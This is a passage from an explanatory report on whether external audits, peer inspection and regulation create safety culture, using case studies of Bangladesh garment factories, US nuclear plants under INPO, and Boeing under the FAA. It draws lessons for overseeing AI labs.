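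The Accord is still growing. By September 2026, its successor, the International Accord, had 300 signatories and also covered Pakistan. Its Bangladesh programme included 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The brands signed up for three years in 2023, and the agreement renews automatically for another three unless a brand opts out.

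### An experiment with safety committees

Bangladesh also responded to the collapse by requiring factories with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Many factories had one only on paper. The 29 brands in the Alliance decided to enforce the rule, and Boudreau persuaded them to take the factories in random order.

The experiment ran in 2017 and 2018 and covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The Alliance put 41 of them through the programme during the study and the other 43 afterwards. In each of the 41, it trained a few committee members and then monitored the committee intensively for six months. It required evidence of each planned activity, checked that evidence by phone and in person, and warned that repeated failures could lead to suspension by all its brands. The threat was credible because the Alliance suspended three of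 the 84 factories during the study for not repairing their buildings.

| Outcome | During or just after intensive monitoring | Four to five months later |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | Up 0.22 standard deviations | Improvement persisted |
| Safety indicators | Up 0.16 standard deviations | Still better, but no longer statistically significant |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | Down 0.14 standard deviations | Better, but significant only in well-managed factories |
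| Wages and number of jobs | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The committees became more active. At the second visit, 56% of those in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were more likely to wear protective equipment and to use machines with proper guards. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15%, though only 62 factories had usable records. Recorded injuries rose slightly, mainly because of minor ones. The rise could be due to chance, or workers may have become more willing to report, as staff did in English hospitals.

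Boudreau found that at 13 of the 36 factories that had started the programme in time, the committee hadn't done a risk assessment, although the Alliance had recorded one. A couple of factories had falsified the record, and at a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. Even with phone calls, visits and a serious penalty, the brands were partly monitoring paperwork rather than what the committees did.

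Only the better-managed factories improved. Outside pressure may do little for an organisation that doesn't know how to respond to it. Encouragingly, the committees stayed active for some months after the intensive monitoring ended, as one would expect if a routine were becoming a norm. But the Alliance was still doing its ordinary monitoring, so the factories remained accountable to an outside body.

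### Audits, orders or money

The Accord brought in engineers, the threat of lost orders and financial help at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them made the factories safer. The factories it covered weren't chosen at random. The government oversaw the 30–40% of the industry outside the two programmes, but those factories had different customers, so they aren't a fair comparison.

Ordinary social audits weren't enough, since both disasters happened in factories that had passed them. But those auditors weren't engineers, so some owners may have made repairs simply because the Accord's engineers were the first people to tell them their building was dangerous.

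The evidence for the threat to orders is better. Boudreau cites a 2019 study by Amengual and Distelhorst, which found that a failing audit grade improved compliance among suppliers to the clothing company Gap if it came with a threat to reduce orders. A weaker threat could also explain why repairs slowed after 2020, but so could the pandemic, and the remaining repairs were probably the hardest.

Money probably mattered for the expensive repairs. The safety committees Boudreau studied got workers to wear gloves but didn't speed up building repairs. She suggests this was because many of the remaining repairs needed large investments and a quarter of the factories had almost finished theirs. To separate the effect of money from the effect of the threat, the Accord would have had to offer loans to randomly chosen factories while threatening all of them equally.

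For an AI lab, an equivalent threat would be a contract in which its biggest customers agreed to stop buying if it failed an audit and refused to fix the problems. The leading labs can afford most fixes, so the threat would matter more to them than help with costs. But a clothing brand can move its orders to any of hundreds of other factories, while a company that has built its products on one lab's model has only a few alternatives, so its promise to leave would be harder to believe. Even some of the Accord's brands didn't keep their promises to leave.

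## American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In Bangladesh, the pressure on factories came from their customers. American nuclear plant operators have put similar pressure on one another since 1979, and people cite their industry most often as proof that oversight can create a safety culture.

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The plant contained the damage, but the public reaction kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. That commission considered nuclear power in 2011 as a model for safer drilling. A presidential commission on the 1979 accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations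 (INPO), a non-profit that evaluates their plants.

American nuclear utilities changed after Three Mile Island mainly because one company's accident had damaged them all. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how the industry changed. Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the utilities understood that a careless operator in one state could turn voters and regulators against plants everywhere.

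The Price-Anderson Act also linked reactor owners financially. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of other reactors have to contribute. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made utilities realise they were insuring each other, and calls the act a "suicide pact".

### How INPO works

INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant every two years. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one visit. They spend two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up their findings and discussing them with INPO's president. They watch operators handle emergencies in a simulator and check whether staff report and correct problems. INPO discourages box-ticking, so its reports aren't checklists.

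Ho Nieh chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), he calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reads out every plant's grade. When the oil spill commission described the meeting, there were 26 chief executives, responsible for 66 sites. About 40% of the grades were 1s, and 10–15% were 3s or 4s. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and a former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

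Outsiders don't see the grades. INPO shares useful lessons with other plants on a private website, but removes the name of the plant they came from.

The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), can also look at the grades in INPO's office, and it charges highly rated plants less for insurance against damage on their own sites. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and might still lose its cover. By 2011 none had tried. Shavell described a problem in which an insurer can't tell how well a utility trains its operators, and this arrangement gets around it because INPO's inspectors watch the operators at work.

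Utilities pay for their own inspections by funding INPO in proportion to the number of reactors they own, but no plant can choose or dismiss its inspectors, much as in the Gujarat experiment. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or nearly $1 million per reactor, and it could match the industry's salaries. However, its board consists of senior utility executives. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of being too easy on some plants and asked whether the industry's money compromises it.

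INPO can't order a plant to close, although during its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The NRC can order closures, and INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants. In 1991, however, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC didn't routinely use INPO's evaluation reports.

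### Asleep at Peach Bottom

INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Much of the detail about the case comes from a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the chief executive they were worried about supervision, accountability and "culture". They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after the company's managers reacted defensively. In October 1986, the inspectors saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

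The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 after mistakes with the rods that control the reactor's power, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. That November, the NRC's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive to complain about the plant.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the company to shut down the one reactor that was running. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) describes early findings that control room staff had at times slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, mostly at night, and that their supervisors knew or should have known. People the company later interviewed also described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

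The oil spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate credited six General Electric engineers. Philadelphia Electric had hired them in late 1986 to sit with the operators on each shift and make them more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, and when nothing improved, they told the NRC.

INPO deserves credit for identifying the underlying problem more than two years earlier. But operators are unlikely to nap while 20 inspectors are on site, just as hospital staff take more care while surveyors are on the ward. The engineers saw the ordinary night shift because they worked that shift.

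INPO's private pressure didn't fix the problem either. According to the commission, a grade of 5 is supposed to trigger a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom was still running 15 months after the evaluation that resulted in a 5. The insurer had been entitled to the plant's evaluation reports since November 1984, but any premium increase was too small to change how the company ran the plant.

INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. It set up a panel of five people from the industry at the chief executive's request, and the panel told the company that its recovery plan wrongly blamed the operators instead of head office. In December 1987 the company refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation, and gave in only after Pate insisted. Pate wrote to the board that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company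 had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs, but apparently nobody at head office.

Pate asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January and resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert. The chief executive retired in April. Three years of confidential warnings had not removed either of them, but both left within months of the letter reaching the regulator and the press. The shutdown must also have helped, because by then it was costing the company about $5 million a month in replacement electricity.

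The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports that the NRC proposed the largest fine in its history, along with fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, or about 200 times the proposed $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. An AI lab would probably also lose most from delay.

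Even so, habits changed slowly. In November 1988, about 20 months into the shutdown and with the plant under close scrutiny, the NRC fined the company another $50,000 because security guards had been sleeping. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989.

### What improved, and why

Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, gave the oil spill commission figures for the whole industry, which World Nuclear News reported.

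| | 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity a typical reactor produced, as a share of the maximum | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor per year | about 7 | usually none |
| Workers' routine exposure to radiation (2010 = 1) | 6 | 1 |

Ellis had an interest in showing progress, but it is hard to hide an idle reactor, so the figures are probably about right. But they measure everyday reliability. Meltdowns are so rare that even a very large fall in their risk would barely show in the industry's accident record.

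It's also hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the utilities joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) explains that the NRC began to hold utilities to stricter operating standards after the same accident. In 2000, the NRC also began using a new system to judge plants more by their performance. Either change could have produced much of the improvement.

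Equipment and experience improved as well. The number of operating American plants grew by about two-thirds in the decade after Three Mile Island, and a new plant usually has more unplanned shutdowns until its staff gain experience with it. The average number of shutdowns per plant would therefore have fallen as these plants aged, even without INPO. INPO deserves some credit for that experience, though, because it shared each plant's lessons with the others and accredited their training.

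Operators also profit from keeping a plant running, which gives them a good reason to maintain the equipment properly even if nobody inspects it. An INPO executive told Camacho that an emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million even when the cause is simple. At the 1980s rate of about seven shutdowns per reactor per year, that would be $70 million per reactor annually.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) studies this motive separately. Starting in the late 1990s, as states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices, so a utility could often pass its costs on to customers. The new owners sold power at market prices and lost revenue whenever a reactor shut down. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety, while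 others expected them to work harder to avoid expensive shutdowns.

Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at those they kept. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all reactors equally, such as better training across the industry. She used several measures of safety and found that it improved after the sales. The reactors also generated more electricity. Her summary for a general audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, is more cautious, saying that safety has not worsened and may have improved.

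INPO and the NRC oversaw both groups throughout, so oversight can't easily explain the difference. But utilities didn't choose at random which reactors to sell, and some buyers may have been better at running reactors because they owned many of them. We also can't infer from the result what profit-seeking owners would do without inspectors. Still, it suggests that many plants could have been safer even after 20 years of peer pressure, and that a change of owner achieved some of what INPO had not.

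### A hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Profit can also work against safety, because checking for damage may require shutting down the reactor. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors suspected that tubes in the reactor lid at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant had cracked, and they prepared an emergency order to shut the reactor down. According to a report by the NRC's inspector general, described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, senior NRC officials held off partly to protect the plant's finances.

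When workers finally inspected the lid in early 2002, they found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole in it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the hole was about four inches by five and went through six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the coolant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

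There had been signs of the damage since at least 1998. According to Argonne National Laboratory, acid and rust had clogged a radiation monitor's filters and built up on air coolers, and an NRC task force concluded that the plant could have prevented the damage. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, so its teams would normally have visited twice in that time.

INPO later identified the cause in a confidential report, which was leaked to the New York Times in November 2002. INPO blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other utilities might be doing the same (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). But it wrote this only after the hole had appeared, and after more than 20 years of telling chief executives that safety came first.

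The company's own checks, the NRC and INPO all missed the damage at Davis-Besse or acted too late. This may be partly because a plant that runs smoothly looks well managed. Corrosion doesn't cause an automatic shutdown until something breaks, so the indicators in Ellis's figures would have looked fine. The NRC's largest fine before Peach Bottom had been $900,000 for an earlier loss of cooling water at Davis-Besse, but whatever its managers learned from that had faded or didn't extend to corrosion. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner had fixed its organisational problems.

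### Falsified records at Tokyo Electric

Inspections had an even worse result in Japan, which was outside INPO's reach. In August 2002 the government revealed that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified safety records. The company listed 29 suspect records of cracks, or signs of cracks, in the cores of 13 reactors, according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002). TEPCO's president and several other executives resigned.

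TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* describes inspections at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1993, 1995 and 1996 that found cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor's fuel. The English version of a report mentioned signs of cracking, but the Japanese version left them out, and TEPCO didn't report the cracks to the ministry that regulated it.

In 2007 TEPCO admitted to nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002, made to get through compulsory government inspections more easily. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* adds that the company would probably escape punishment because too much time had passed. When an inspector relies on a company's records, the company can save money by changing the record of a crack instead of fixing it.

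According to Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO's internal inquiry found that maintenance staff had come to believe they didn't need to report a fault as long as it didn't make the plant unsafe. Staff who expected inspections had developed a bad safety norm of deciding for themselves what the inspectors needed to know.

As at Peach Bottom, a General Electric employee revealed the truth. General Electric had inspected reactors for TEPCO, and the employee told the ministry in mid-2000, but the ministry took no public action for two years, according to Modern Power Systems. In both cases the contractors had seen the evidence and didn't depend on the plant's managers for promotion. AI labs also use outside contractors, and a lab's auditors might learn more by interviewing them than by reading the lab's records.

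### Whether peer pressure would work on AI labs

Utilities had strong reasons to listen to INPO. An accident at one plant threatened them all, they didn't compete for customers, INPO kept bad grades private, and the NRC could step in if they ignored INPO's advice. Any industry standards body for AI, which several people have proposed, would start with fewer of these advantages.

An AI lab's failure would hurt other labs only in some cases. A disaster involving one lab's model could bring strict rules for all of them, much as Germany gave up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in Japan. But a smaller failure might just send the lab's customers to its rivals. Nuclear utilities founded INPO only after Three Mile Island set back their whole industry, and no AI accident has done that yet. Labs also don't have to pay for each other's accidents, although a law like the Price-Anderson Act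 or a mutual insurer could change that.

Competition is a bigger obstacle. When the utilities founded INPO, most had a local monopoly, so one could lend its best engineers to another without losing business. Labs compete for customers, investors and researchers, and an inspector on loan from a rival could learn valuable training methods. The oil spill commission saw similar problems with creating a body like INPO for drilling. Oil companies might not want to reveal their technology, and would need assurances that working together on safety didn't break antitrust law.

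Competition doesn't necessarily end an industry's shared safety inspections. The owners of American reactors stayed in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, after half the reactors moved into competitive markets. But all plants sell the same electricity, so a plant has less to lose when a competitor copies its maintenance routine than an AI lab has when a competitor copies its methods. Labs would therefore probably need permanent inspectors who don't work for any lab.

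Labs could easily keep their grades private, and managers may speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear. Ellis, the former INPO chief, lists confidentiality among the reasons that INPO works. But secrecy gives up the publicity that Johnson found so effective with workplace fines. INPO could work without publicity because it had an insurer and a regulator behind it. Without similar backing, a lab's bad grade would be known mainly to its competitors, who might welcome it.

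AI labs have no regulator like the NRC, which licenses every reactor and gave Peach Bottom 36 hours to shut down. Even in nuclear power, this regulatory backing may be weakening. The NRC plans to inspect plants less, and Camacho reports that Nieh justifies this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) warns that developments over the past year have challenged the agency's independence. Peach Bottom's managers ignored INPO until the NRC acted, so inspecting plants less because INPO works well could make INPO less effective.

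AI labs resemble the new companies designing small reactors more than they resemble the utilities of 1979. Many of these start-ups come from Silicon Valley and have never run a reactor. By April 2026, only one of the nine start-ups in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho it was too early to commit fully because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee its kind of reactor. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said that newcomers haven't seen the benefits of INPO and tend to regard it as red tape. Some may have to join anyway, because insurers refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

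## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Aircraft makers, like nuclear utilities, answer to a regulator that can stop their business. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, the factory that builds it and each plane it produces. In the year to September 2023, the FAA completed 76 audits at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). That September, workers at Renton closed a panel in the side of a new 737 without the four bolts that should have secured it. The panel blew out on 5 January 2024, at nearly 15,000 feet.

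The two seats beside the hole were empty, and nobody died. But few companies get as much outside scrutiny as Boeing, so its record casts doubt on the idea that audits produce good safety norms.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA lets some Boeing employees do much of its checking. Boeing pays them, but they approve design documents and sign certificates on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has held its current authority to run this system since 2009, according to Aviation News Online's *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture*, and American law has allowed some kind of delegation since the 1950s.

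The FAA delegates because it has too few people, and because the engineers who best understand a new system usually work for the company that designed it. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. At the time, an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did delegated work.

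These employees see everyday work, as the General Electric engineers did on Peach Bottom's night shift. But Boeing decides their pay and promotion and could end their careers, which gives it more power over them than Gujarat's factories had over their auditors, who lost one client if they upset a factory. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the delegated staff who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

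AI labs' own staff run most of the safety tests on their models, and a government short of experts might be tempted to delegate to them in the same way. It would then need to protect those employees from pressure by their managers.

### What Boeing left out about the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, but in 2016 extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off.

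A group within the FAA decides how much training pilots need. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the change and misled this group about it. The group removed MCAS from its report, so airlines' manuals and training also left it out. Boeing had a financial reason to keep the training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training.

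Accounts differ on how far this was deliberate deception. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA staff who certified the design that MCAS now worked at low speeds. One of the two pilots stood trial, and his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that the company had made him a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Either way, the information did not reach the FAA staff who decided on training. An auditor at an AI lab who relies on one team's account of a system could easily miss important information in the same way.

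MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down on two flights after a sensor gave false readings, and the pilots couldn't regain control. The crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months.

Under the 2021 settlement, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met the settlement's terms. Boeing had to improve its programme for preventing and detecting fraud and report to the department on its progress. No independent monitor checked those reports. The three years were due to end on 7 January 2024, two days after the panel blew out.

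### The missing bolts

The panel, called a door plug, fills a space where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. Someone at Renton opened it in September 2023 so that a contractor could repair faulty rivets nearby. The one member of the door team who usually opened door plugs was on leave, and nobody on the team that day had ever opened one. Someone closed it the next day, when no one from the door team was on shift. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, never established who opened or closed it.

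Boeing required anyone who removed a part to create a record, which would have prompted an inspection once the part was reinstalled, but nobody created one. The instruction on when to create a record was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases where the requirement applied.

Boeing and the FAA had known for years that workers struggled with this instruction. Boeing revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. Employees complained about it through Speak Up, the company's internal reporting system. Between 2018 and 2023 it featured in 16 regulatory cases, nine of which Boeing had reported itself. Each time, Boeing proposed a remedy, such as a revision, a training session or an email to staff, and the FAA accepted it. Managers tried to fix the instruction by adding clarifications, which made it longer and harder to follow.

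Checks at Boeing found the problem repeatedly, and each finding led to action, but nobody made sure that the action had worked. In Gujarat and Bangladesh, by contrast, auditors falsified their findings or didn't look. The NTSB found that the FAA's systems for planning audits couldn't identify recurring faults. The FAA usually destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case. Its 76 audits at Renton produced 68 alleged violations, none of which mentioned the instruction. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's poor training, guidance and oversight caused the accident, and that the FAA's ineffective oversight contributed to it.

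Apollo argued that audits are pointless if their findings lead to no action. Boeing's case suggests that someone also has to check whether the action worked. If an auditor finds that a lab's staff keep skipping a safety review, and the lab responds with a longer policy document, the auditor should keep the finding open until staff have stopped skipping the review.

The FAA had also tried to improve Boeing's safety management as a whole. In a 2015 settlement, Boeing agreed to set up a formal system for spotting risks before they caused harm. The system began operating in 2021, and the FAA accepted it because the necessary processes and procedures were in place. Boeing had complied with the settlement, but the people building the planes hadn't heard of the norm it was meant to create. After the blowout, investigators interviewed 15 people who worked on or around the 737 line. None could explain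 what the system was, and most thought "safety culture" meant avoiding injuries at work.

### The audits after the accident

The FAA then spent six weeks auditing the 737 line. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, according to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). One failed check concerned the door plug. TipRanks, citing a New York Times article, reported that inspectors counted 97 alleged violations in all. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the 737's fuselage, underwent 13 checks. Most outlets reported that it failed seven, though FLYING's *FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues* put the number at six.

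The number of failures is a poor measure of how dangerous each one was. The New York Times reported that inspectors had seen Spirit's mechanics use dish soap to fit a door seal. The NTSB later noted that an engineering drawing for the door plug allowed dish soap for that purpose, and that the mechanics' mistake was to use petroleum jelly, which Spirit's engineers judged harmless. But Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, said the problems went beyond paperwork and included how workers managed their tools and the order in which they did jobs.

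The emergency audit found 97 alleged violations in 89 checks, or 1.1 per check. The previous year's 76 audits had found 68, or 0.9 per audit. The two sets covered different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the FAA had been finding problems at about the same rate before the accident. The main change was in how it responded. Whitaker told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections.

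In 2020, after the crashes, Congress ordered a study of Boeing's safety culture by a panel of outside experts. The panel did most of its work before the blowout. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and ran seven surveys, according to The Air Current. It also interviewed more than 250 people, and it published its report in February 2024.

The ODA Expert Review Panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Koenig (2024) reported that staff who checked Boeing's planes doubted they could raise problems without retaliation, and that constant changes to training and procedures had confused people. The panel also found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegated staff, which made it harder to interfere with their work, but managers could still punish them through their pay or layoff ranking. The FAA agreed with all 53 of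 the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

The NTSB was less sure about the factory floor. Most of the workers it interviewed were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, and none said anyone had pressured them to do work beyond their abilities. But one manager feared reprisals for reporting problems, and a team leader didn't believe reports were really anonymous. The NTSB prepared a wider survey of Boeing's staff but cancelled it after a seven-week strike, because the answers would no longer have reflected the culture of September 2023. Instead, it asked the FAA to convene an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

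Some employees made more serious claims. Sam Mohawk, a quality inspector at Renton, told Senate investigators that Boeing had lost track of hundreds of faulty 737 parts. He also alleged that managers had parts moved out of sight after the FAA gave notice of an inspection in 2023. Boeing said that it was reviewing the claims and that it encouraged staff to report concerns. If Mohawk is right, Boeing did roughly what Heyes predicted polluting companies would do, which is arrange their plants for inspectors.

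### What failing cost Boeing

The FAA's fines were the smallest part of the cost. In September 2025 it proposed a fine of $3.1 million, which it said was the most the law allowed, for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including those behind the blowout. In one of the violations, the FAA said, a Boeing employee pushed a delegated colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, though the colleague had decided that the plane didn't meet the standards. Delegated staff had described similar pressure in 2016.

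| Date | Consequence for Boeing | Size |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Criminal penalty over the MAX | $243.6 million |
| January 2021 | Compensation for airlines and victims' families | $2.27 billion |
| Early 2024 | Initial compensation to Alaska Airlines | about $160 million |
| May 2025 | Further criminal penalty | $243.6 million |
| May 2025 | Additional money for victims' families | $444.5 million |
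| May 2025 | Required spending on safety, quality and compliance | $455 million |
| September 2025 | Fine proposed by the FAA | $3.1 million |

The criminal case ended without a conviction. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 settlement by failing to set up and enforce a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the government would choose an independent monitor. The department then agreed not to prosecute if Boeing made the payments listed under May 2025 and hired a compliance consultant. Lawyers for the victims' families objected that this let the company off. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, although he wrote that the agreement didn't secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

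Boeing broke its promises about compliance and got a consultant of its own choosing instead of a monitor. An AI lab watching this would learn that a big company can negotiate the consequences of failing, even after a second failure.

The FAA's limit on production was harder to negotiate. In January 2024 the agency capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports a further increase to 47 in the summer of 2026.

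For most of the cap's first 17 months, Boeing couldn't build the 38 planes a month it allowed, and Michigan Public (2025) reported in June 2025 that the company had only recently returned to that rate. The cap therefore probably held production back for about five months, from May to October 2025. If Boeing would otherwise have built 42 planes a month, it built about 20 fewer, worth $1.1 billion in sales at a typical price of roughly $55 million after discounts. At an assumed profit margin of 15%, it lost about $165 million in profit. The loss will be rather smaller if Boeing makes up the sales later, since it has years of unfilled orders.

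If Boeing would instead have built 42 planes a month from the start, the cap reduced its output by about 80 planes and its profit by about $660 million. That rate is hard to believe, because Boeing delivered only 265 of its 737s in 2024, down from 396 in 2023. The drop of 131 planes amounts to about $7 billion in sales, far more than the cap can explain. Boeing had slowed the line to fix its quality problems, under pressure from the FAA, and then lost seven weeks to the strike.

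Even the lower estimate is about 50 times the FAA's proposed fine, though it is less than either criminal penalty. The cap also gave managers at Renton no reason to rush towards a 39th plane, whereas a fine would have left them in as much of a hurry as before. Boeing could get the cap raised by showing the FAA that quality had improved, much as violators in Harrington's model could earn a return to lighter inspection. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent to the cap would be a regulator delaying the release of the lab's models.

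A cap has less effect on a company that can't reach it. By November 2026, Boeing was still building 42 planes a month and struggling to reach 47, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). Withholding approval may then be the stronger threat. Boeing once expected to deliver its largest MAX model, the MAX 10, in 2023, but the FAA approved it only in October 2026, after technical and regulatory problems. OPB reported that customers were waiting for 1,555 of them. Boeing's new 737 line in Everett, Washington, also can't deliver planes until the company completes an FAA audit, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

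### What had changed by 2026

The most dependable change is to the door plug itself. Boeing and Spirit designed extra catches that hold the plug in place even if someone forgets the bolts, and cords that keep removed bolts hanging in plain view. Workers can't fit the cabin wall over the plug until the catches are engaged. In 2025, Boeing expected to start installing these in new planes in 2026.

Boeing changed its routines too. New members of the door team now have to do each task ten times under supervision. A plane with important jobs unfinished can't move to the next position on the line until staff have assessed the risk and planned how to deal with it. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six measures of quality, including hours of rework per plane and the number of jobs unfinished when a plane leaves the factory. In June 2025 the NTSB credited both organisations with improving their training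 and processes, but said they still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025).

The FAA told CBS News that it has "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing. It took away the company's right to issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX planes in 2019, and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing's delegated staff issued them in alternating weeks. The two groups reached similar findings, so the FAA gave the job back to Boeing in July 2026. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said government inspectors could now concentrate on catching defects earlier in production.

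Taking turns was a sensible test, a bit like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that the inspectors and Boeing's staff checked different planes. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own. The test therefore shows that they can apply the FAA's standard under close watch, but not whether they will still apply it in a few years if a delivery is late and the FAA is no longer comparing results.

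Employees' reports are as hard to interpret as they were in English hospitals. The FAA received 126 reports from Boeing whistleblowers in roughly the first five months of 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. But the FAA was encouraging people to come forward, and the blowout had been in the news for months. The whistleblowers also might not have gone to the government if they had trusted their managers to act. In a company survey in 2025, 67% of employees said they were proud to work at Boeing, down from 91% in 2013. Such a large fall doesn't suggest that the disconnect the panel found had ended, though pride isn't a measure of safety culture.

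This looks more like compliance under close supervision than a new norm, though some of the routines could become one. In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how well the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Focal News reports that Boeing blamed delays in its wing shop for the slow increase in production and said it wouldn't rush. Moving more slowly than the FAA allows might show real caution, but Boeing may simply have been unable to go faster.

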